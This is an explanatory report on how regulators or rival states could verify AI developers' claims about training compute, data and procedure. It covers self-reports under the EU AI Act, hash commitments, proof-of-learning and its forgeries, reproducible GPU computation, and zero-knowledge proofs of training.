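# Verifying AI training: cryptographic proofs, hardware-attested logs and inspection by AI agents

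## What would a verifier need to know about a training run?

Verifying AI training means checking a developer's claims about how it produced a model. A government may cap the computing power used to train a model or ban certain kinds of training data, and two governments may agree on such rules. Someone then has to find out whether developers comply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following agreed rules, usually by detecting violations.

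The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from computer security. The prover is the developer or state that makes a claim about its training run, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model, assumes that the prover may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. This excludes provers that would comply without being checked and those that would break the rule openly, since catching them requires no special method.

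### The parts of a training run

A neural network consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for using them to calculate an output from an input. Training usually starts with random weights and improves them gradually. In each training step, the developer's computers run the next batch, a small portion of the training data, through the network and measure how wrong the outputs are. They then calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error (this set of directions is the gradient) and adjust all the weights slightly that way. Shavit describes a large run as making thousands or millions of these updates, on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, over weeks or months.

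A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so the developer splits them into shards, and each chip stores and updates its own shard. The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not erase weeks of work. The developer also chooses the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the batch size, the distance the weights move at each step, and the random seed that determines the starting weights and how the data is shuffled. Shavit calls the hyperparameters, the data in sequence and the intermediate weights together the training transcript. With the full transcript, anyone could in principle repeat the training and get nearly the same model.

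Developers measure the work in a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. Shavit lists 3.14 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and 2.56 × 10^24 for Google's PaLM of 2022. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, the German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an Austrian regulator's estimate of about 3.8 × 10^25. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second. A thousand of them running continuously at that rate would take just under four months to do 10^25 operations.

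### Four claims

A claim about compute gives the total number of operations. Regulators care about this number because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, though the link is loose. Scher and Thiergart say that the size of a pre-training run is sometimes a proxy for risk. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* points out that an efficient design could reach dangerous capabilities with less compute than an inefficient one that just exceeds a compute threshold.

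A claim about data concerns what the model learned from, for instance that the text contained no code for breaking into computers. How hard it is to verify depends on how strict the rule is. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think their methods could verify a rule on 90% of a frontier model's training data. They don't say the same of a rule on all of it, since a developer could break that rule with a small amount of computing.

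A claim about procedure covers which training methods were used, in what order and with which settings. A rule might limit the share of steps that use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Many plausible rules combine several claims. Shavit gives the example of a rule that a model trained with more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on code generation may not exceed a set score on agreed tests. To check compliance, a verifier needs to know the compute used and the training procedure, and needs a way to test the finished model.

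The remaining claim is completeness, meaning that the prover ran nothing relevant beyond what it declared. This is much harder to support, because even perfect evidence about a declared run doesn't show whether there was another run in a different building. Watching that building doesn't help much either because, as Shavit observes, training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in the code and the data.

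Baker and colleagues divide the problem into declared and undeclared work. For declared work, the verifier has to establish that the declaration is accurate and that the work is allowed, since a developer could accurately declare a dataset full of prohibited biological sequences. For undeclared work, it has to rule out both secret use of known data centres and the existence of secret ones. The arrangement is about as strong as its weakest check, because a developer that wants to cheat will target that check. For example, a developer that can hide a second training run has little reason to lie about the one it declares.

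### Secrets and self-reports

Although the obvious solution is to hand over the whole training transcript, developers will not do that, for good reasons. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model without having paid to train it, and can pass it on undetected. Baker and colleagues count weights and algorithms as an AI company's core intellectual property, a source of economic and perhaps one day strategic advantage. The training data may also contain private information about individuals. Information about who owns how many chips, and where, is less sensitive.

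So governments mostly rely on what developers report. The clearest example is the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* page includes this threshold in the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, after that summer's amendments. The Commission, the EU's executive, can change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

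The developer estimates its own training compute. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and it may argue in the same notification that its model should not receive the classification. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notification includes the estimated compute and the method behind the estimate. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) list a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach for estimating compute.

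Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for 100 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that on average. Multiplying these figures gives a hardware-based estimate of about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. An architecture-based estimate uses the size of the model and its training data, with a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of a word. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The two estimates are close, which is reassuring if the inputs are true, but every input comes from the developer.

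Developers can be fined for giving the European Commission incomplete or misleading answers to an information request, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate developers, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. The requests do not imply that any of the companies broke the law.

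Fines penalize developers for lying but don't reveal the lie. If a developer never notifies the Commission, the Commission may designate the model once it "becomes aware" of it, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. For most proprietary models, outsiders have only estimates of the training compute.

### Fixing a record without showing it

A developer can also change a self-report later. Cryptographic hashing addresses this with little computation. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, often 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. In Shavit's proposal, a chip hashes its shard of the weights at random moments and stores the hash. When the verifier later asks for the shard, the prover has to produce the real one,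 because a substitute would give a different hash.

A hash can therefore serve as a commitment, a short published value that fixes data without revealing it. If the verifier suspects that a batch is a particular document, it can hash that document and compare the hashes, so the prover must add secret random padding to the data before hashing it.

In a toy run with four batches, B1 to B4, the prover pads and hashes each batch to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, and h3 and h4 together to get h34. It then hashes h12 and h34 together to get the Merkle root, a single hash that commits to all four batches. The prover publishes this root.

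Later the verifier asks to see B3. The prover sends B3 with its padding, plus h4 and h12. The verifier hashes B3 to get h3, combines that with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, B3 is the batch the prover committed to, and the verifier has seen nothing of the other three. If the prover had swapped in a cleaned-up B3, h3 would have changed, and so would h34 and the root. With four batches this saves almost nothing over publishing four hashes, but with a million the prover still publishes one root, and opening a batch takes about 20 extra hashes, because each level of the tree halves the number of hashes.

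The match does not show that the prover trained the model on B3, because the prover could commit to four harmless batches and train on four others. Showing that the committed data produced the finished weights is much harder, and most of the technical work on verification addresses that problem.

A check is sound if a false claim has only a small, stated probability of passing it. Suppose the prover claims that four batches are all clean when one contains banned material. A verifier who opens one batch at random will miss the banned material three times in four, so the check has very poor soundness. If a quarter of the batches in a very long list break the rule, opening 17 at random cuts the chance of missing them all to under 1% (0.75^17 ≈ 0.0075). If only one batch in a million breaks the rule, the same 17 openings will almost certainly miss it. A soundness figure therefore means little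 unless it specifies the false claim it applies to.

Opening B3 also reveals its contents to the verifier. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The prover supplies a mathematical proof that it knows a batch that leads to the published root and passes an agreed test for banned material. The verifier learns that this statement is true and nothing else about the batch. The same method can also verify a training step, by proving that updating one committed set of weights with a committed batch yields another committed set of weights.

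Cryptographic proofs of training extend this idea to the whole run, so that the verifier can check that a committed model results from training on a committed dataset. Hardware-attested logs are records of what a machine ran, signed by a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In agent-based inspection, AI agents read the developer's code, job logs and messages, much as a human auditor would with enough time.

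### Two kinds of verifier

How useful any of this is depends on who is checking whom. A domestic auditor has legal authority. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model when the developer's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risk, and a developer that refuses access faces a fine. Under the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators looked at. Outside experts must commit to confidentiality and maintain security protocols.

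An auditor with these powers can protect a developer's secrets largely by legal means, and can demand records it lacks. One remaining difficulty is staffing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 people. Another is that even deep access to a model does not show everything the company's chips have done.

The verifier could also be a rival state. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their report as an answer to how the United States and China would check each other's compliance with an agreement. Neither could fine the other or search its offices, and each would get only the access that the agreement grants. Because they are also competitors, neither could rely much on the other's promise of confidentiality, so the verification method itself would have to prevent secrets from being revealed.

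The cheater is also far more capable. Shavit notes that a prover with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine the mechanisms the chip uses to attest to its software, and that a government could make several companies each contribute a few chips to a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues therefore ask that verification work even against states determined to conceal a violation.

States can bargain for access instead of relying on a technical method to replace it. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. The START treaties on nuclear arms are a precedent. Under them, as Shavit recalls, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in exchange for certainty about American ones. Refusing to cooperate would be suspicious whether the verifier is a regulator or another state,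 but a regulator can respond with a fine, while a state has to consider sanctions or leaving the agreement. The same evidence can also be worth more to one verifier than to another. A log signed by an American-designed chip might well satisfy a regulator in Washington, but a Chinese inspector would first want to know who else holds the signing key.

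## Can a verifier check a run by repeating parts of it?

Training is a long sequence of calculations, so a verifier with the same data, settings and starting weights can repeat some of them and compare the results. Repeating them all would take as much computing as the original run. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out that a government checking every developer this way would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers together. Methods based on recomputation therefore repeat a small part of the run. Their value depends on how the verifier picks that part and how close a match it demands.

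### Proof-of-learning

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a way for a prover to show that it had done the work of training a model. They intended it for ownership disputes between a company that trained a model and a thief who has only the finished weights.

During training, the prover saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. It also records which items of the dataset went into each batch, a hash of those items, and the hyperparameters. It encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it. It then signs the record and publishes it with a date, so that nobody else can copy it and claim to have had it first.

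The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the prover says they were random, the verifier tests whether the numbers in each layer look like draws from the declared distribution. In the experiments, the weights of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, failed this test after about seven training steps on average, when the model was still barely better than guessing. If the prover started from an existing model, it must also supply a record for that model.

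Next the verifier measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints and picks the segments with the largest moves in each epoch (one pass through the dataset). For each segment, it loads the earlier checkpoint and trains on the recorded batches to produce its own version of the later one. The segment passes if the distance ‖W′ − W‖ between the verifier's weights W′ and the prover's weights W is no more than a tolerance δ. Jia and colleagues chose the largest moves because honest updates tend to be small, while a forger will probably need a large move somewhere to connect made-up checkpoints.

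The tolerance is needed because an honest repetition rarely gives exactly the same numbers. To see how large it had to be, Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20 for 200 epochs on 50,000 images and compared the repetition error with the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated the whole run from the same start, the new model was 0.955 of that distance from the original, nearly as far as an independently trained one. When they restarted from saved weights at every step, the error was about 0.001. Small discrepancies build up with every step, so the verifier has to start from a checkpoint and repeat only a short stretch of training.

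This creates a trade-off with storage. Developers often save a checkpoint once an epoch, and even over that interval the error stayed well below that of an unrelated model. But each segment is then a full epoch, so a verifier that checks one segment per epoch repeats the entire run. Saving checkpoints ten times as often cuts the recomputation to a tenth but multiplies the storage by ten. The extra storage is negligible for a small image classifier, but Shavit notes that a single checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes.

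### From ownership to compute rules

Shavit adapted the idea to regulation. A chip stores a hash of the weights at a random moment. The prover must supply a training transcript that leads to those weights, and the verifier recomputes parts of the transcript. If the transcript is genuine, the verifier can use it to work out how much compute the training used and to examine the data and settings.

A regulated developer is harder to catch than a model thief because it knows the true training transcript and may be willing to pay double to hide a banned run. A thief doesn't know how the training went and gains nothing from a forgery that costs more than training the model honestly. Shavit calls the stricter requirement of catching such a developer "proof-of-training-transcript", and left the problem of meeting it efficiently and provably to future work.

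He suggests some partial measures. The prover can commit to its settings and data before training, when nobody yet knows what the weights will be at a snapshot. Every run can be required to start from weights that a known random generator produces from a short seed. Without this rule, a developer could split one long run into several "separate" runs under the compute limit, each starting where the last one ended. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods, so that the prover has to commit to a transcript without knowing what would reveal cheating.

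### Tying a run to its data

Published forgeries had broken the early proof-of-learning schemes before Choi and colleagues took up the problem. Some forgers picked "random" starting weights that were close to the finished ones. Others made up training data, or reordered real data, so that each step moved the weights where they wanted. Both methods depend on the prover being free to choose the starting weights or the data order. Choi and colleagues propose a protocol, proof-of-training-data, that removes this freedom.

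The prover hashes every item in the dataset, then hashes the list of hashes together with a short number of its own choice to produce the random seed. Public generators turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one document changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the whole order. A forger would have to design its data before knowing the starting weights, and any later adjustment would change the weights and order again. Choi and colleagues argue informally, without claiming a proof, that finding a second dataset that leads to the same model is infeasible.

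Their other tool is a test for temporary overfitting. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. For a data item d and a checkpoint W, they define

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d,

where the loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are. M jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d, and then gradually fades. The verifier can therefore test whether a checkpoint came from the declared data just by running the model on some of it, which is cheaper than training. Using 1% of the items in each segment, the tests cost about 1.3% of the original training compute. That figure leaves out the cost of recomputing any segment that looks suspicious.

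Choi and colleagues tried this on the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They found the same pattern in the published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, and it was clearer in the larger models. They then simulated several kinds of cheating.

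In a gluing attack, the prover reports the start of one run and the end of another as a single run, which hides whatever the second model learned before the join. The weights jumped visibly at the join, and the model's traces of earlier data ended there. A more careful prover can spread the jump over several invented checkpoints on a straight line between the two runs. This produced a smooth loss curve, but the invented checkpoints lacked the overfitting that real training causes, and a test on 1% of the data detected them.

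Secretly added data was harder to catch because the overfitting test can't find it when the verifier doesn't know which items to test. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text or 5% computer code to one segment, the weights moved further than in neighbouring segments, and recomputing the segment confirmed that something was wrong. They also simulated a prover that skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data in a segment, and the overfitting test flagged even small omissions. They present these results as plots without detection rates, so the experiments do not yield a soundness figure.

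They acknowledge that the method misses a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, so it can't rule out copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. A prover might also shrink a suspicious jump by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reports. The committed seed does not work for reinforcement learning, because the data doesn't exist until the model produces it. This is a serious gap, since rules such as Shavit's limit on reinforcement learning for code generation concern this kind of training.

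### How many segments to check

Checking random segments works like opening random batches of committed data. If the prover has falsified a fraction f of a run's equal segments, each random pick is honest with probability 1 − f, and k independent picks are all honest with probability (1 − f)^k. The verifier therefore hits at least one false segment with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1% of the segments in a 10,000-segment run are falsified, a verifier that repeats 300 segments at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of picking at least one false segment, and it repeats only 3% of the training. That chance depends on the fraction falsified and hardly at all on the length of the run. With a million segments, 300 checks would still give about 95%, for 0.03% of the compute.

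If only one of the 10,000 segments is false, the same 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding it. The verifier would have to repeat 95% of the run to raise that chance to 95%. Missing the false segment matters little for a rule on total compute if it misstates only its own share of the work, but in a gluing attack, one false segment can hide an entire earlier run.

Random checks therefore work best alongside checks of suspicious segments. In the combined protocol of Choi and colleagues, the verifier runs the low-compute tests on every segment, then recomputes the segments that fail and some chosen at random. The random checks also guard against a prover that adds banned data to every segment, which makes all the weight changes larger, so none stands out.

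The prover must commit to every checkpoint before the verifier picks which segments to repeat, because a prover that knew the 300 segments in advance could run those honestly and falsify others.

Shavit uses the same kind of calculation to decide how many chips to inspect. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and may not use more than roughly 10^25 operations in a run, and each chip stores a hash of its weights about once every ten days. Inspectors would need to sample about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of twice the allowed size within a month of its end. If the limit were at the level of GPT-3, they would need to sample about 24,000 a year, because a developer can hide a smaller run on fewer chips.

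All of this assumes that a false segment fails when the verifier recomputes it. A forgery that stays within the tolerance will pass however many segments the verifier checks.

### Why the same step gives different numbers

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The graphics processors (GPUs) used for training add up many products in parallel, and different types of GPU divide the work differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) could repeat a run exactly on one type of GPU, but three types of Nvidia GPU gave three different models, even with the same software version, random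 seed and deterministic settings.

A tolerance lets honest provers pass despite these differences, but it also lets a forger submit any weights within δ of the right answer. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss small direct changes to the weights, which could insert a backdoor. The verifier can't simply tighten the tolerance, because honest developers with different hardware would start to fail.

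If both parties got identical numbers, the verifier would need no tolerance and could compare short hashes instead of full sets of weights. Srivastava and colleagues achieve this by having both parties calculate with 64-bit numbers and round each layer's output to 32 bits, which removes most discrepancies because they are in the last digits. But sometimes a result falls almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and one machine rounds up while the other rounds down. The prover therefore logs which way it rounded, and the verifier follows the log in these close cases.

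This method produced identical weights on all pairs of the three GPU types, both for training an image classifier with 23 million weights and for fine-tuning a GPT-2 model with 117 million. Rounding without the log did not make the weights identical, although the auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per training step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the compressed log took up about 20 megabytes per step. A dishonest prover could manipulate the log, but this would only let it choose among models that were trained on the agreed data with the agreed settings and differ in a few roundings.

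*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) fixes the order of the additions instead. Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, where each number in the result is a sum of products. Verde's software lets a GPU calculate many of these sums at once, but always adds the terms within each sum in the same order. On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, training a language model with about a billion weights took 67% longer than with standard software. On the smaller T4, it took almost five times as long.

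This software runs on a single GPU and handles only 32-bit numbers. Large runs use thousands of chips that have to combine their results, and developers commonly use lower precision to save time and memory. Srivastava and colleagues also leave distributed training to future work. The two experiments show that exact repetition is possible for small models, which is far from showing that it is possible for a frontier run.

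*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes a different way to handle inexact matches. The verifier asks the prover to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts a randomly chosen output well. Any part of the output that the computation fails to predict could carry the results of undeclared work, so a better prediction leaves less room for cheating. This limits how much a forger can gain from the tolerance for inexact matches, which a simple pass-or-fail test does not.

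### Settling a disagreement

Exact repetition also lets disputes be settled with very little computing. In refereed delegation, a protocol by Arun and colleagues, two or more parties run the same training job, and a referee resolves the dispute if their results differ.

Suppose two parties disagree about a run of 10,000 steps, and each has hashed its weights every 100 steps. The referee compares the lists and finds that the hashes match up to step 4,200 and differ at step 4,300. Both parties repeat those 100 steps, hashing every one, and the first difference is at step 4,217. They then list the hashes for every operation within that step, and the referee finds the first operation with matching inputs but different outputs. It does that operation itself to see who is wrong. With 100 checkpoints at each level, the parties repeat about 1% of the run to settle the dispute.

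The protocol gives the right answer if at least one party is honest, but the referee may accept a false result if all of them are dishonest. It also requires at least two full runs, which at least doubles the computation. This is still far less than cryptographic proofs require, which Arun and colleagues estimate at 10,000 times the original computation or more.

A regulator is unlikely to pay for a second frontier run. But a verifier that has recomputed a single segment and got a different answer can still use the narrowing procedure to show a court or a treaty body the exact operation where the prover went wrong. The procedure also protects the prover, because an auditor can't just allege a mismatch.

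### Who gets to hold the data?

A verifier needs the data and the weights to recompute any part of a run. Choi and colleagues assume the developer trusts the verifier to keep them secure, and the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues works only if the trainer is willing to show the auditor the weights. A developer might trust a domestic regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality, but would not trust a rival state.

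Shavit proposes using a cluster of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The prover first gives the verifier only hashes of its transcript. Later, the prover brings the data, settings and checkpoints into the cluster, where software confirms that they match the hashes and recomputes the chosen segments. The cluster then reports whether the checks succeeded. It can also run agreed tests on the data and the finished model, so the verifier learns whether the prover followed the rule without seeing the material.

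Such a cluster would have to be large. Three per cent of a run of 10^25 operations is 3 × 10^23, about as much as training GPT-3 took. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need nearly nine days to do it. The cluster's hardware must also reproduce the developer's results closely enough, which is difficult if the developer uses its own specialised chips. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could repeat a chosen segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often, and then do the same for one of the shorter intervals, until the remaining piece is small enough for the verifier to repeat. The shared cluster could then be much smaller.

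Joint clusters are still proposals. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that combines a mutually verified data centre with special verification hardware in ordinary ones, and says it could be possible within a few years with serious effort. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, aims for a system that rival states could quickly fit to existing data centres.

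The hardest requirement is that both sides trust the same machines, because the verifier relies on the cluster's answer and the prover needs to be sure that nothing else leaks. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, published on the forum LessWrong, describes a design meant to work without any chip that both sides must trust. The prover commits to its records and keeps them. The verifier later requests a random subset, which the prover enters into a secured environment that discloses only what the two sides agreed on. Repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring are supposed to make that environment trustworthy. The design uses recomputation for now and would replace it with zero-knowledge proofs if those become practical.

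## Can a zero-knowledge proof cover a whole training run?

A zero-knowledge proof can, in principle, cover a whole training run. The prover trains the model on its own machines, does a great deal of extra computing, and publishes a proof that anyone can check without seeing the data or the weights, so nobody has to trust a shared cluster. Researchers have proved the complete training of a very small model this way. For neural networks, they have proved single training steps and worked out how to join them, but proving each step takes so much computing that covering a frontier run is far from feasible.

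### From a calculation to a set of equations

Proof systems calculate in a finite field, a set of whole numbers that wraps around like the hours on a clock. In the field with 97 numbers, 50 + 60 = 13. Real systems use a prime number between about 31 and 256 bits long instead of 97.

The prover first writes the computation as constraints, which are equations between numbers in the field. For a neuron that calculates y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the constraints are u = w₁x₁, v = w₂x₂ and y = u + v. The witness is the list of all the values, including intermediate ones such as u and v. The prover commits to the witness and then has to show that it satisfies every equation.

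Checking the equations one by one would take as long as the original computation and reveal the witness. Most provers for large models use the sumcheck protocol, which checks a sum of many terms in a few rounds. Suppose a committed table holds the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2, and the prover claims they add up to 10. The formula f(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y gives these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1.

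1. The prover adds up the two values of y and sends the result as a line in x, which is 4 + 2x. The verifier checks that the line's values at x = 0 and x = 1 (4 and 6) add up to 10.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, where the line has the value 14. The prover now has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 14. It sends the line 8 − 2y, whose values at 0 and 1 (8 and 6) do add up to 14.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 7, where this line has the value −6. The prover opens its commitment at the point (5, 7), and the verifier checks that f equals −6 there.

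A prover that claimed a total of 11 would have to send a line different from the true one in the first round. Two different lines cross at most once, so at a random x the false line almost certainly has the wrong value. The prover then has to justify that wrong value in the next round, and the last check fails. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

This suits neural networks because every number in a matrix product is a sum of products. Other functions, such as exponentials, need a lookup argument. A public table lists every valid pair of input and output, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a prover, also called VeriLoRA, for fine-tuning language models. Its tables have 65,536 entries. The inputs to the model's exponentials cover a much wider range, so the prover splits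 each input into five pieces and looks them up separately.

Two additions turn this into a zero-knowledge proof that the prover can publish. The prover hides the values in its messages behind commitments, because the plain messages would leak information about the table. It also replaces the verifier's random choices with hashes of everything it has sent so far, so the verifier doesn't need to be online. This method is called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic.

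### Why rounding is hard to prove

Take 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088, which a computer with three significant digits rounds to 5.61. In whole numbers, 123 × 456 = 56,088, and this has to become 561. A finite field has no operation for dividing and rounding. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, handle it with a constraint in their system, ZKAudit. The prover supplies the rounded answer b and a remainder r that satisfy

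2 × 56,088 + 100 = 200b + r, with r between 0 and 199.

The only whole-number solution is b = 561 and r = 76. Checking that r is less than 200 requires a separate lookup table, because numbers that wrap around have no natural order.

That example uses fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number has the same number of decimal places, so every product is divided by 100. Chips usually train models in floating-point arithmetic, where the decimal point moves with the size of the number. For 4.56 × 7.89 = 35.9784, the chip keeps 36.0, so it drops three digits from 359,784 instead of two. The prover would have to show how long each product is, how many digits to drop and where the decimal point goes. A chip has circuits for this, but in a proof each decision adds constraints and lookups. Sums are also awkward, because sumcheck treats them as exact, but a chip rounds after each addition.

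Most systems therefore prove a fixed-point version of the training. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues multiplied every number by 2^15 and rounded it to a whole number. On three image datasets, the resulting models came within 0.7 percentage points of the accuracy of ordinary 32-bit training. When they always rounded down instead, the accuracy of some image classifiers fell by about 10 points. A larger factor gives more precision but makes proving slower, because it enlarges the lookup tables. Proving one update on one image took 47.5 seconds with a factor of 2^12 and 328 seconds with 2^15.

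If a developer has already trained its model in floating point and repeats the run in fixed point to prove it, the repeat ends with different weights, so the proof covers a model that the developer doesn't use. To get a proof of the model it uses, the developer has to do the original training in fixed point. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists as an open question whether number formats that suit proofs preserve accuracy in training. Cryptographers are also studying proofs for inexact arithmetic, as in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026), and others prove random samples of the floating-point operations that the chips ran.

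### Joining a million steps

A proof of one training step covers the outputs, the gradient and the update from one committed set of weights to the next. The proof of the following step starts from the new committed weights, so the steps form a chain.

If each training step has its own proof, the verifier has to check every one. ZKAudit's proofs are about 9 kilobytes each and take 10 milliseconds to check, so a million of them would fill about 9 gigabytes and take nearly three hours to check.

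Recursion lets a single proof cover the whole run. Checking a proof is a computation, so the prover can prove that it has done the check. The proof of step 2 then also shows that the proof of step 1 is valid, the proof of step 3 does the same for step 2, and the last proof covers every step. The prover can also merge proofs in pairs, halving their number each round. A million proofs need 20 rounds, and many machines can share the work. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a recursive system called Kaizen. Its proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however many steps it covers.

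### What a valid proof establishes

The verifier learns that the prover knows a dataset matching the published commitment, and that the stated algorithm turns this dataset and the stated starting weights into the committed final weights. The statement being proved also specifies the architecture, the settings and the number of steps, so the verifier can work out the compute. In ZKAudit, the verifier sees the architecture but not the weights.

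Verifying a rule about the content of the data requires a second proof about the same committed dataset. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried this with a copyright check on 1,020 photographs of flowers, proving that none closely resembled a rightsholder's image. They put the cost at $108, or about 10 cents a photograph. A valid proof can still fail to establish the property the rule is about, and it doesn't cover other runs.

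The mathematical part of the check is very unlikely to miss a false calculation. Liao and colleagues use a field of about 2^254 numbers, and the chance that a false calculation passes sumcheck or a lookup is roughly the number of values checked divided by the size of the field. With a trillion values, that chance is less than one in 10^60.

The guarantee therefore depends mostly on the assumptions behind the rest of the system:

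- **Commitments.** Many provers, including VeriLoRA, use commitments that a cheater could break by computing discrete logarithms on an elliptic curve. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this on an ordinary computer, but a large quantum computer could. Commitments based on hashes probably avoid this weakness.
- **Hash functions.** The prover must not be able to find two datasets with the same hash. The Fiat–Shamir heuristic also treats the hash function as if its outputs were random.
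- **Setup.** One version of ZKAudit needs public parameters made from secret random numbers, and anyone who knew all of these secrets could forge proofs. More than 75 participants contributed to the parameters that ZKAudit can use, and a single honest one is enough. Another version needs no such setup.

None of these assumptions requires trusting a chip manufacturer, which makes proofs attractive to rival states. The setup need not be an obstacle either, since each state could contribute its own secret and destroy it afterwards.

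Both sides have to trust the software or check it. Xia and colleagues tested a public release of zkLLM, a prover for language models, and found that a proof still passed after they changed the model's weights, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim. A verifier relying on that release could not have told from a valid proof which model produced the output.

### Results so far

Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) introduced the first practical protocol in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. It covers logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each feature one weight. They trained the model on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Policharla (2024), one of the researchers, estimates in a summary with the same title that the protocol adds about 4,000 times the computation of the training itself.

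Kaizen and ZKAudit moved on to neural networks that classify images. VeriLoRA then reached language models with 13 billion weights by proving only low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which a developer freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, known as an adapter. The proof covers the whole calculation, though training changes only the adapter.

| System | Model | One proof covers | Prover time | Size | Verifier time |
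|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression protocol (2023) | About 1,000 weights | The whole run | Under 10 minutes, after about an hour of preparation | Under 350 MB | About 30 seconds |
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11, 10 million weights | A step on 16 images, joined to all earlier steps | 15 minutes per step | 1.63 MB | 0.13 seconds |
| ZKAudit (2024) | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million weights | A step on one image | Up to 328 seconds | 9 kB | 0.01 seconds |
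| VeriLoRA (2025) | OPT-13B, adapter only | A step on one text sample | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments | 233 MB of commitments | 3.7 seconds |

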